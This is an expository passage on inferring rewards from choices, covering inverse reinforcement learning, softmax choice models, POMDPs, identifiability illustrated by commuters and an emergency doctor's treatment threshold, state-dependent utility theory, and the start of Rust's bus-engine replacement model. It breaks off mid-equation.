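# Inferring rewards from choices in sequential and partially observable decision problems

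## What it means to infer a reward from choices

To infer a reward from choices is to work backwards from what someone did to what they value. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives typical cases: an economist watches workers pick among job offers, a health researcher studies doctors' treatment decisions, and an engineer records expert helicopter pilots. Each wants to find a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each situation (or to each action in each situation) that measures how good it is for the person choosing. When choices follow one another in time, economists call the subject dynamic discrete choice. Computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning, because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and searches for good behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,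 survey both fields and show that they began independently and arrived at closely related mathematics. The largest published application they know of is a model of travellers' route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips.

The *agent* is the person, animal or machine that makes the choices. The *observer* is the person or program that tries to infer the agent's reward.

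Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention in passing a traveller with two ways to get to work. One is a direct train. The other involves a change and is a little faster, unless she misses the connection. On most mornings she takes the direct train. She may dislike changing trains, or she may not mind changing but dread arriving late. Either preference explains her choices, and an observer who only needs to guess what she will do next Monday doesn't need to know which is right. But suppose the railway promises to hold the second train for late passengers. If she dislikes changing, she will mostly keep taking the direct train, but if she dreads lateness, she may well switch.

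This is the question of *identifiability*, or whether all the explanations that fit the data agree on what matters. Under the usual formal definition, which *A general theory of identification* (2020) takes as its starting point, a model is identifiable if different values of its unknown quantities always produce different distributions of data. A reward is therefore identifiable if no two reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Rewards usually fail this strict standard. Researchers call a reward *partially identifiable* when the data rule out some reward functions but leave several that fit.

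The set may still be good enough for the observer's purpose. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a precise condition for this. Write f(r) for the data that a reward function r would produce, and g(r) for whatever the observer wants to compute from r. The ambiguity is harmless if f(r₁) = f(r₂) always implies g(r₁) = g(r₂). For the traveller, f gives her choices under today's timetable. The ambiguity is harmless if g gives her choices under that same timetable, but not if g gives her choices once the trains wait.

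Some ambiguity about the reward is harmless for nearly every purpose. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that two reward functions defined on states lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task exactly when they differ by the same constant in every state. A reward that is known except for this constant is *identified up to a constant*. The observer can set the reward of one state to zero and measure the others relative to it, much as one picks a zero for a temperature scale.

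### Lotteries and noisy choices

The direct train takes 60 minutes. The route with a change takes 50 minutes if the traveller makes the connection and 80 if she misses it, which happens one time in ten. In decision theory, the second route is a *lottery*, a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The standard way to value a lottery is to assign each outcome a number, its utility, multiply each utility by the outcome's probability, and add the results. The sum is the lottery's *expected utility*. If every ten minutes of travel lowers utility by one, the direct train has a utility of −6 and the other route has an expected utility of 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−8) = −5.3, so a traveller who cared only about time would choose the route with the change.

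Two travellers, Ana and Bea, each care about something else as well. Ana dislikes changing, so a change lowers her reward by a further 1.7 units whether or not she makes the connection. Bea doesn't mind changing, but a missed connection makes her late for work, which lowers her reward by a further 17 units. Ana values the route with a change at −5.3 − 1.7 = −7, and Bea values it at −5.3 − 0.1 × 17 = −7, so both prefer the direct train by one unit.

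If people always took the option with the highest expected utility, Ana and Bea would take the direct train every single morning. Real people vary. The most common way to allow for this is the *softmax* rule, which economists know as the multinomial logit. The probability of choosing option a is

P(a) = exp(U(a)/λ) / Σ exp(U(b)/λ),

where U is expected utility, the sum runs over all the options b, and λ is the *noise level*. With λ = 1 both travellers take the direct train on 73% of mornings. With λ = 0.5 the figure is 88%, and with λ = 5 it is 55%, not far from a coin toss. As λ shrinks towards zero, the better option wins every time.

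Under this rule, the *log-odds* of two options, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, equal the difference in their utilities divided by λ. Choices therefore carry information only about differences in utility, and adding 100 to both utilities leaves the probabilities unchanged. Doubling all the utilities together with λ also leaves them unchanged, so the observer has to fix the noise level, or some other unit, by convention.

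The noise is also useful to the observer, because how often someone takes the worse option is evidence of how much worse it is. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if the agent behaves optimally, a reward that is the same everywhere fits any behaviour, since every action is then equally good. The softmax rule excludes that explanation for Ana and Bea, because an indifferent traveller would split her mornings evenly, and they don't.

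When the railway starts to hold its trains, the route with a change always takes 50 minutes. Ana values it at −5 − 1.7 = −6.7 and still takes the direct train on 67% of mornings. Bea values it at −5 and takes the direct train on only 27%, although no amount of the old data could have distinguished her from Ana.

There are two standard explanations for the noise in an agent's choices. Economists usually suppose that the agent always picks what is best for her that day, but that small influences the observer cannot see, such as rain or a heavy bag, shift the utility of each option. If these shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a roughly bell-shaped curve, the softmax rule follows. Computer scientists more often suppose that the agent gets a bonus for keeping her behaviour random, as measured by its entropy. Kang proves that both explanations give the same choice probabilities when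 the scales of the shocks and the bonus are matched, so an observer cannot tell from any record of choices which is right. Rawat and Rust find the bonus psychologically odd, since it is not clear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own behaviour. Skalse and Abate use the train example to defend it. They argue that a person with limited abilities may avoid plans that go badly wrong after one mistake, and that the entropy bonus roughly captures this.

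### Choices that lead to further choices

The route with a change is really a small sequence of events, and most of what people do is like that. The standard description is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of

- a set of states s, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions a;
- a *transition model* p(s'|s,a), the probability of each next state s' given the present state and action;
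- a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much the next step counts compared with the present one;
- a reward function r.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Amin and Singh call everything except the reward the *environment*. The term is convenient because the observer often knows the environment and lacks only r.

A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards over a run: the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, also interpret γ as the probability that the run continues after each step, so that the discounted return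 equals the total reward the agent can expect before the run ends.

Two functions summarise the future. V(s), the *value function*, is the return the agent can expect from state s onwards. Q(s,a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a now and then carries on as usual. The two are linked by a recursion that bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s'),

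where the sum runs over next states s'. An agent that always chooses perfectly has V(s) = max Q(s,a), the value of its best action.

On Ana's journey, the first leg takes 20 minutes. She then either catches the connection, with 30 minutes to go, or misses it, with 60 to go. Since the trip ends after two steps, γ can be 1. Choosing the route with a change brings an immediate reward of −2 − 1.7 = −3.7, and the expected future reward is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × (−6) = −3.3, so Q is −7, as before. For Bea, the immediate reward is only −2, but a missed connection is worth −6 − 17 = −23. Her expected future reward is therefore 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × (−23) = −5, and her Q is also −7. Choices reveal differences in Q, which combines the immediate reward with what the agent expects later based on her transition model, but the observer wants to know how much of Q comes from r.

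An agent with noisy choices needs a slightly different recursion. The equation for Q stays the same, but the maximum gives way to a smooth version of it,

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ),

where the sum runs over actions. Together the two lines form the *soft Bellman equation*, and the policy is the softmax rule with Q in place of U. Such an agent is *soft-optimal*. At her home station Ana has Q-values of −6 and −7, and her soft value is −5.69, a little above the better of the two. On the economists' story, the extra 0.31 is what she gains by being free to take whichever route happens to suit her that morning.

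Skalse and Abate distinguish the soft-optimal agent from the *Boltzmann-rational* agent. Both choose by softmax, but the Boltzmann-rational agent applies it to the Q-values of an agent that always chooses optimally, so it plans as if its own future choices will be free of noise. The soft-optimal agent takes that noise into account. The two agents behave identically in a one-off choice but can differ over many steps, where an observer who assumes the wrong one misjudges how the agent chooses.

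The symbols below keep their meaning throughout. (Economists often write β for γ, and Rawat and Rust write σ for λ.)

| Symbol | Meaning | Ana at her home station |
|---|---|---|
| r | reward | −6 for the direct train, −3.7 for the first leg of the other route |
| p | transition model | 0.9 to catch the connection, 0.1 to miss it |
| γ | discount factor | 1, because the trip is short and ends |
| λ | noise level | 1 |
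| π | policy | 73% direct, 27% with a change |
| Q | value of an action, future included | −6 direct, −7 with a change |
| V | value of a state | −5.69 |

The notation for a reward can hide an assumption about the transition model. A reward can attach to states, r(s), to states and actions, r(s,a), or to whole transitions, r(s,a,s'). Ana dislikes an action, booking the route with a change. Bea dislikes a state, standing on the platform after the train has gone, or equally the transition that puts her there. Most authors use r(s,a), because averaging a transition reward over the possible next states always gives the same Q-values. Skalse and Abate warn that this equivalence holds for only one transition model, and Bea's case shows why. Averaged over today's odds of missing the train, her penalty of 17 comes to 1.7, the same as Ana's, so r(s,a) doesn't distinguish their rewards. Once the trains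 wait, Bea's average falls to zero, while Ana's stays at 1.7.

### When the agent cannot see the state

So far the agent has always known what state she was in. A *partially observable Markov decision process* drops that assumption. The agent receives an observation o after each action, with a probability O(o|s',a) that depends on the action and on the state it led to, and must work out from these clues where it might be. Its *belief state* b gives a probability to each possible state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

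b'(s') is proportional to O(o|s',a) × Σ p(s'|s,a) b(s).

The update applies the transition model to the old belief, multiplies each state's probability by the probability of the observation given that state, and rescales the results to sum to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four squares in a row, numbered from west to east. Square 3 is the goal, which the agent recognises when it gets there, and the other three look alike. A step east works nine times in ten and otherwise goes west; at either end, a step into the wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent starts out sure only that it is not at the goal, so its belief is (1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3). It steps east. Before it looks around, the transition model gives these probabilities:

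- square 1: 0.1 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.067, from failed steps in squares 1 and 2;
- square 2: 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3;
- square 3: 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.333;
- square 4: 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, from an agent already up against the east wall.

The agent looks and does not see the goal, which rules out square 3. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.667, and dividing by that total gives the new belief (0.1, 0.45, 0, 0.45). After another step east, again with no goal in sight, the belief is (0.1, 0.164, 0, 0.736), so the agent now believes it has probably been walking into the wall.

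The belief state contains everything from the agent's past that is relevant to its present situation, so the agent can treat the belief as the state and plan as before. An action's expected immediate reward is the average of r(s,a) over the states the agent thinks possible, weighted by how probable it thinks each one is.

This seriously complicates the observer's task, as another example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. Listening gives −1 and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. With no information, opening a door has an expected reward of (10 − 100)/2 = −45, so it is better to listen. Hearing the tiger once on the left raises the belief that it is there from 0.5 to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected reward of 0.85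 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is still worse than listening again. When the problem repeats indefinitely, the best plan is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If the accuracy drops to 65%, the agent should wait for a lead of five, even though its rewards are the same. An observer who still thought the accuracy was 85% could easily conclude from the extra listening that the agent was unusually afraid of tigers or found listening rewarding.

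### Three obstacles

An observer can end up with the wrong reward for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ as well.

One source of uncertainty is too little data. Over ten mornings, Ana will take the direct train about seven times, but five or nine wouldn't be very surprising. Over a thousand mornings, the uncertainty about how often she takes it shrinks to a percentage point or two.

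Another difficulty is that several rewards fit even perfect data. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, separated this from the shortage of data by splitting inference into two steps, first from the observations to the probabilities behind them, and then from those probabilities to the quantities that govern behaviour. The second step is the identification problem. Manski, in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, points out that more data of the same kind will not solve it, though stronger assumptions can ease it. After a million mornings under the old timetable, the observer would know that the direct train's share is 73% but still could not tell Ana and Bea apart. A different kind of data can help, as the new timetable did. In sequential problems, the best-known source of this ambiguity is *potential shaping*, a change of reward that is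 built from a function of the state and leaves behaviour unchanged.

The last obstacle is a wrong *choice model*, the rule the observer assumes to connect rewards and beliefs with choices. Clara cares only about minutes, but she wrongly believes that she will miss two connections in three. She therefore values the route with a change at −5 × 1/3 − 8 × 2/3 = −7 and takes the direct train on 73% of mornings, like the other two. An observer who assumes *rational expectations*, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities, will fit her choices perfectly but wrongly infer that she dislikes changing or dreads being late. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates this sort of error, where the agent does not choose in the way the observer assumes, from the less serious problem of a statistical model too limited to represent the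 agent's behaviour. A richer statistical model would fix the second problem but not the error about Clara, because the observer would still infer a definite reward that isn't hers.

No choice model of human beings is exactly right. Most methods assume, for instance, that people discount the future by the same factor at every step and are indifferent to risk, and Skalse and Abate cite many psychological experiments that contradict both assumptions. They find that the standard models tolerate some kinds of error, but even a slight mistake about the discount factor or the transition model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. They also report that Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a learner which tries to infer the choice model from the same data as the reward, and prefers simple explanations, will always have degenerate solutions open to it. Some information about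 how the agent chooses therefore has to come from outside the record of its choices.

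## One-off choices: a doctor deciding whether to treat

An emergency room doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient with chest pain for a heart attack. She has the patient's records and some test results, but they leave the diagnosis uncertain. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, use this case to ask how much an observer can learn from one-off choices under uncertainty. They call the problem *inverse decision theory*, a name from earlier work by Davies and by Swartz and colleagues on doctors who decide on treatment from a few yes-or-no tests. The observer sees the records of many patients and whether the doctor treated each one, and wants to know how she weighs treating someone who is healthy against sending home someone who is having a heart attack.

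Let x be the evidence about a patient and q(x) the probability of a heart attack given that evidence. For now, we assume the doctor and the observer both know q(x) for every patient.

Laidlaw and Russell show that the doctor's decision is a very simple partially observable Markov decision process. It has two hidden states (heart attack or not) and two actions (treat or send home). The transition model depends on neither the state nor the action, because the next patient's condition doesn't depend on the last patient's condition or on what the doctor did. The discount factor therefore makes no difference, and the doctor's belief state is just q(x).

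### Four costs and one threshold

Suppose the doctor's costs, in arbitrary units, are these:

| | Patient is healthy | Patient is having a heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0 | 11 |
| Treat | 2 | 3 |

Part of this cost is out of her hands. A patient with a heart attack costs at least 3 whatever she does, and her decisions don't affect how many such patients come in. Only the extra cost of a mistake can influence her choice. A needless treatment costs F = 2 − 0 = 2 more than sending the patient home, and a missed heart attack costs M = 11 − 3 = 8 more than treating it. Multiplying F and M by the same number doesn't change which action is cheaper, so the observer may rescale them to add up to one. This leaves a single number,

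c = F/(F + M),

which here is 0.2. A needless treatment then costs c, a missed heart attack costs 1 − c, and correct decisions cost nothing.

The reduction loses information about how strongly the doctor would prefer that a patient had been healthy in the first place. If she thought every heart attack 100 units worse, treated or not, c and all her decisions would stay the same, because she only chooses between actions for a given patient.

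The doctor should choose the option with the lower expected loss. Treating has an expected loss of (1 − q)c, since it is a mistake only if the patient is healthy. Sending the patient home has an expected loss of q(1 − c). The second minus the first is q − c, so treating is at least as good whenever q ≥ c. With c = 0.2, she treats anyone whose risk is 20% or more, which matches her view that one missed heart attack is as bad as four needless treatments.

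### Why uncertain cases are the informative ones

Each decision puts a limit on c. If the doctor treats a patient with a risk of 35%, her c is at most 0.35, and if she sends home a patient with a risk of 15%, it is at least 0.15. Her decisions about patients with risks between those two values narrow the range.

If the tests are perfect, q is always 0 or 1. Every doctor then treats the patients who are certainly having heart attacks and sends the others home, so the observer learns only that c lies between 0 and 1, which he already knew. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method of analysis or amount of data can narrow this range. They give the example of a traveller who may carry a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine her after a negative result from a test that is never wrong. But if she has some symptoms and no test result, people will disagree about whether to quarantine her, and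 their decisions show how they weigh public health against individual freedom.

This went against what others had expected. Researchers who had worked on inverse reinforcement learning with partial observability described it as the combination of two hard problems. They had reason to worry, because in the example of the tiger behind the door, an observer who misjudged how well the agent could hear would misread its rewards. Laidlaw and Russell avoid this problem by assuming that the observer knows how strong the doctor's evidence is.

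The result about clear-cut cases also assumes that the doctor never makes random mistakes. Under the softmax rule, her log-odds of treating would be (q − c)/λ. With c = 0.2 and a noise level of λ = 0.1, they are 8 for a certain heart attack and −2 for a certainly healthy patient, and the observer could recover both c and λ from those two numbers without seeing any uncertain cases. But this doctor would treat 12% of the patients she knew to be healthy and send home about one in 3,000 of those she knew to be having a heart attack. Laidlaw and Russell find such random lapses unrealistic in an emergency room. If they did occur, tiredness or a mislaid chart would explain them better than the doctor's view of the costs.

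### How many patients it takes

To pin down c, the observer needs patients whose risk is close to c, and the number he needs depends on how common they are. Laidlaw and Russell measure this by p_c, which is roughly the density of patients around the threshold. More exactly, at least a share p_c ε of all patients must have a risk between c and c + ε, and at least the same share a risk between c − ε and c. The observer can then estimate c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

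m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

patients. The proof is short. The chance that m patients all miss the band just above c is at most (1 − p_c ε)^m, which is no more than exp(−m p_c ε). For the m given, that is at most δ/2, and the same goes for the band just below. If neither band is empty, the observer has seen the doctor treat someone just above the threshold and send home someone just below it, and any estimate that fits both decisions is within ε of c.

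If risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p_c is 1, and 185 patients are enough to find c to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. If nine patients in ten are clear-cut and the risks of the rest are spread evenly, the number rises to 1,845. With perfect tests, p_c is zero, and no number of patients is enough to find c that precisely. Halving the error takes twice as many patients, which is better than usual. The observer would need four times as many mornings to halve the error in an estimate of how often Ana takes the direct train. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no other method can improve on this rate for c by more than a constant factor.

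An observer who only wants to predict the doctor's decisions needs to know much less. Suppose no patient at her hospital ever has a risk between 10% and 50%. Any c in that range then predicts every decision correctly. The ambiguity matters only if she moves to a hospital with different patients, or if someone wants to compare how she weighs the two errors with a medical guideline.

### Doctors who use only some of the evidence

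A hurried doctor with c = 0.2 might check blood pressure and heart rate but ignore the electrocardiogram. Among patients with one set of readings, half have a worrying electrocardiogram and a risk of 50%, and the other half have a normal one and a risk of 10%. She estimates everyone's risk at the average, 30%, and treats them all. In another group, split the same way, the risks are 30% and 2%, so she estimates 16% and sends everyone home. An observer who assumes she used the full record will reach a contradiction, because treating a patient with a 10% risk implies that c is at most 0.1, while sending home a patient with a 30% risk implies that c is at least 0.3.

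If the observer knows what evidence the doctor ignores, the observer can calculate each patient's risk from only the evidence she uses. The contradiction then disappears, and c lies between 0.16 and 0.3. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the same sample size is then enough as for a perfect doctor, with p_c now measuring how many patients have a risk near c on the evidence she uses. Their proof covers any restricted set of rules in which raising c can only change the best rule's decisions from treating to not treating. The set of rules based on a fixed selection of the evidence always meets this condition.

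The observer's task is harder if he doesn't know which evidence the doctor uses, because he has to work that out as well. The number of patients he needs can then grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the error can take four times as many. The number also grows with the variety of rules she might be following. If she uses s items out of a record of n, it grows in proportion to s log n, so a much longer record requires relatively few extra patients.

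Even this also requires that two different ways of selecting evidence don't lead to decisions that are almost but not quite the same. Laidlaw and Russell give a case where this condition fails. Patients have two test scores, which are always both positive or both negative. One doctor reads only the first score and has c = 0.4. Another reads only the second and has c = 0.6. Given the score each reads, both do best to treat exactly the patients with positive scores, so they treat the same people and no amount of data can tell them apart.

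Laidlaw and Russell show that an observer cannot identify c by assuming only that the doctor is nearly optimal, meaning that her average loss is within some small amount of the best possible. If few patients have risks between 40% and 60%, a doctor whose c is 0.6 loses very little by treating everyone in that range, and her choices then look exactly like those of a doctor whose c is 0.4. To recover c, the observer needs to know what kind of errors the doctor makes.

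### When the doctor has her own probabilities

All of this assumes that the observer knows what the doctor believes the risk to be. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that the true risks are rarely known in practice, but say there are many statistical methods for estimating them. Those estimates help an observer who doesn't know the true risks, but they don't account for a doctor who is mistaken about them, as Clara was about her connections.

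Suppose a doctor's c is 0.2, but she believes that every patient's risk is half its true value. She treats when she believes the risk is at least 20%, which is when the true risk is at least 40%. The observer, who knows the true risks, sees a sharp threshold at 0.4 and concludes that c = 0.4. This would mean she thinks a missed heart attack is only 1.5 times as bad as a needless treatment, when she actually thinks it is four times as bad.

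Nothing in her decisions could correct him. A threshold at 40% shows that her c equals whatever she believes about a patient whose true risk is 40%, and there are many ways to fill that in:

| Her belief when the true risk is 40% | Her c | Needless treatments as bad as one missed heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 9 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 4 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.67 |

The doctors in the table make the same decisions today, but they would decide differently if the hospital gave them an accurate risk score and they trusted it. The doctor in the second row would start treating at a 20% risk, while the one in the third row would carry on as before. The difference also matters if the hospital writes the inferred c into a guideline. Doctors following the guideline would send home a patient with a 30% risk. By the second doctor's own standards, that has an expected loss of 0.3 ×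 0.8 = 0.24, against 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for treating.

Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating c separately for different groups, such as patients with and without insurance, and treating a difference as a sign of discrimination. Comparing thresholds has an advantage over comparing how many treated patients turn out to be ill, because that figure also depends on how many patients in each group are far above the threshold. But a difference in estimated c can come from the doctor's beliefs about risk rather than her values. Suppose she applies c = 0.2 to everyone but underestimates the risk of uninsured patients by half. The observer will estimate c as 0.2 for the insured and 0.4 for the uninsured, as if she cared less about missing an uninsured patient's heart attack. The observer is right that treatment is unequal, since uninsured patients with risks between 20% and 40% go untreated whatever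 the cause. But the observer is wrong about the cause and will probably choose the wrong remedy, because this doctor needs better information about risk.

A similar error arises if the doctor knows the risks but doesn't maximise expected utility. According to prospect theory (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979), people give too much weight to small probabilities, and an observer would mistake these distorted weights for preferences. In sequential problems, the belief that causes the error is the agent's belief about the transition model.

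### Why choices do not separate probability from utility

The doctor's case is an instance of something general. Expected utility is a sum of products, so anyone who multiplies a probability by some factor and divides the matching utility by the same factor leaves it unchanged. Let P(s) be a person's probability for state s, let u be her utility function, and let f(s) be the outcome of act f in that state. For any other probabilities P*(s) that are never zero where P(s) isn't,

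Σ P(s) u(f(s)) = Σ P*(s) × [P(s)/P*(s)] u(f(s)).

The right side describes a person with different beliefs, whose utility function depends on the state because the factor in square brackets does. She gives each act the same expected utility as the person on the left does, so she makes the same choices. Baccelli (2019) concludes in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that P* could be anything, including equal probabilities for every state.

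Baccelli retells an example in which a dollar and a euro will be worth the same if a certain event happens, and a dollar will be worth half a euro if it doesn't. Someone is indifferent between receiving a dollar if the event happens and receiving a dollar if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her either way will conclude that she gives the event a probability of 1/2. But in euros, she is indifferent between one euro if the event happens and half a euro if it doesn't. If the observer assumes instead that a euro is worth the same to her either way, he will conclude that her probability is 1/3. The beliefs he infers from the same bets therefore depend on which currency he counts in.

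Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) seemed to show that this couldn't happen. Savage started from a person's preferences among acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state of the world. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, he proved that if these preferences satisfy certain axioms, they fit expected utility with exactly one set of probabilities and a utility function that is fixed except for its zero and unit. An observer could then infer a person's beliefs from her bets. If she would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, she must think heads more likely.

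This reasoning works only if the prize is worth as much to her after heads as after tails. Two of Savage's axioms seem to guarantee this but don't. One, state neutrality, requires that learning the state never changes how she ranks the outcomes. The other requires that the size of the prize never changes which event she prefers to bet on. Both allow the rescaling above, because multiplying all the utilities in one state by a positive number doesn't change their order within that state, and it doesn't change her bets if her probability for the state changes to compensate. To get unique probabilities, Savage must also assume that utility doesn't depend on the state at all, and no choice could show whether that is true. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, wrote that the uniqueness is "predicated on the convention that the utility function be state-independent".

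The assumption is also plainly false in some cases. Money may be worth more to someone who is ill than to someone who is well, or less, and any sensible analysis of health insurance has to allow for that. For the emergency doctor, the state is whether the patient is having a heart attack, and the outcomes she cares about include the state in their description, as "an untreated heart attack" does. Savage needs her to have preferences about every combination of state and outcome, including an untreated heart attack in a patient who isn't having one. The Stanford Encyclopedia contains the same objection, using the example of an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. State-independence is meant to settle how utilities compare across states, but c is itself a comparison between a cost in one state and a cost in the other, so the assumption would have to be applied to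 what the observer wants to find out.

Karni's solution was to use more information than choices alone. In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, Karni and Schmeidler (1980) derive probabilities and utilities together without assuming any relation between a person's preferences in different states. In a later version of the paper, the extra information is the person's preferences among imaginary lotteries with stated probabilities, whose prizes are combinations of a state and an outcome. An observer might ask the doctor whether a 10% chance of a missed heart attack is better or worse than a 40% chance of a needless treatment. If she finds them equally bad, her c is 0.2, and her threshold at 40% then shows that her beliefs are mistaken. The probabilities are unique, except in states where she finds all the prizes equally good. The drawback is that she has to answer a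 question about an imaginary case, and an economist who trusts only observed choices won't accept her answer. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler keep to Savage's framework instead. They accept that many probabilities fit and offer an economic reason for selecting one of them.

One way to learn more from choices alone, which goes back to Jacques Drèze in 1961, is to observe a person who can influence which state occurs. If the doctor could also choose between preventive programmes that change her patients' risk, the observer would see her act under several sets of probabilities while her utilities stayed the same. A correction that hides a false belief under one programme will generally fail under another. Baccelli proves, under some restrictive assumptions, that choices determine the beliefs uniquely once there are as many independent sets of probabilities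 as states. With two states, two different sets are enough. He points out that the argument also covers some people who cannot influence events but depart from expected utility, such as those who are unsure of the probabilities and judge each act by the worst ones they consider possible. It does not help with someone who maximises ordinary expected utility and cannot affect the state.

### Jeffrey and Bolker's looser answer

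In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory without Savage's separation of states from outcomes. A person has preferences among propositions, such as "I send this patient home", and every proposition has a probability and a utility. The utility of a proposition is the average of the utilities of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition holds. Sending the patient home could mean sending home a healthy patient or one with a heart attack, and its utility lies between the utilities of those two cases. Since the state is part of the proposition, the theory doesn't need to assume that utility is independent of the state. It also doesn't need impossible acts, whereas Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, observes that Savage's approach requires people to consider gambles in which, say, a coin toss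 decides tomorrow's weather.

The price is that preferences no longer fix the probabilities completely. The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out how much freedom remains, and Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, presents the theorem for Jeffrey's theory. If utilities are measured from the value of things as they stand, so that the average over all possibilities is zero, then any other pair that fits the same preferences has the form

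P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + kU(A)) and U′(A) = aU(A) / (1 + kU(A)),

where a is positive and k is any number that keeps 1 + kU(A) above zero for every proposition A. Suppose that good news and bad news each have a probability of 1/2, with utilities of 1 and −1. Taking a = 1 and k = 0.5 gives good news a probability of 3/4 and a utility of 2/3, and bad news a probability of 1/4 and a utility of −2. (This works as long as no more specific piece of news is as bad as −2 on the original scale.) An observer can't tell whether the person thinks bad news likely and moderately bad, or unlikely and very bad.

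This determines the probabilities less fully than Savage promised, but far more fully than when utility may depend on the state and the probabilities can be chosen freely. Here a single number k moves all the probabilities together, according to how good or bad each proposition is. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* describes the remaining freedom as a built-in form of imprecision, which extra conditions can remove. One option is to treat judgements about which of two propositions is more probable as data in their own right. Another is to assume that utility has no upper or lower limit, since any k other than zero would then make some probability negative. However, Broome notes that nobody has given an intuitive account of what preferences must be like for utility to be unlimited in this way.

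The gain over Savage comes partly from using a different kind of data. Jeffrey's preferences are about which news would be more welcome, and that can differ from what a person should do. Broome discusses someone playing a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player does better by being nasty, whatever the other does) against a twin who thinks just as she does. Learning that she will be nice would be good news, since her twin probably will be too, but her being nice doesn't cause her twin to be nice. He concludes that the theory works better as an account of value than of decision. This limits its use to the observer in the emergency room, who would need to know how the doctor ranks a treated heart attack against a healthy patient sent home. The doctor never gets to choose between those two, and the hospital's records contain only her choices.

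## Choices over time: when to replace a bus engine

Unlike the emergency doctor's decisions, a garage manager's decisions affect the ones he faces later, because an engine he keeps this month will have more miles on it next month. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the city bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher either kept each bus's engine or replaced it with a rebuilt one. Rust wanted to infer from these choices how much Zurcher thought an ageing engine cost him.

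Zurcher gave Rust the records of 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, with monthly odometer readings and a diary of repairs. Rust concentrated on the 104 newest buses, on which Zurcher had replaced 60 engines. Zurcher replaced the engines of the newer buses 57,600 miles earlier on average than those of the buses built in 1975. This is puzzling because a replacement cost $9,499 on the newer buses and $7,513 on the 1975 ones, and the higher cost would be a reason to wait longer.

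### From immediate costs to long-run values

The state x in Rust's model is the mileage since the last engine replacement, divided into 90 bands of 5,000 miles. If Zurcher keeps the engine of a 1975 bus, the mileage a month later is in the same band 39% of the time, one band higher 60% of the time and two bands higher 1% of the time. If he replaces the engine, the mileage goes back to zero and grows from there in the same way.

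Keeping the engine has a reward of −c(x), where the running cost c(x) includes maintenance, fuel, insurance, and whatever Zurcher thought breakdowns cost in lost passengers and goodwill. Rust had no separate figures for these items, so he could only estimate their sum. Since choices depend only on how this cost changes with mileage, he set c(0) to zero. Replacing the engine has a reward of −RC, where RC is the replacement cost.

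If only mileage mattered, the best plan would be to replace every engine at the same mileage. But Zurcher replaced engines on the 1975 buses at anything from 121,300 to 387,300 miles. Rust supposed that Zurcher also knew things missing from the records, such as a failed component, a driver's report that the bus was running well, or a lack of space in the workshop. Each month these add a random shock to the reward of each action, and Zurcher takes these shocks into account when he plans. Rust could have added a random error to the fixed threshold instead, but this would have meant that Zurcher made a perfect plan and then departed from it for no reason.

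In a one-off choice, Gumbel shocks lead to the softmax rule with the immediate utility U. Here Zurcher picks the action with the highest sum of shock and long-run value, so the same rule applies with Q in place of U:

Q(x, keep) = −c(x) + γ Σ p(j) V(x + j)

Q(x, replace) = −RC + γ Σ p(j) V(j)

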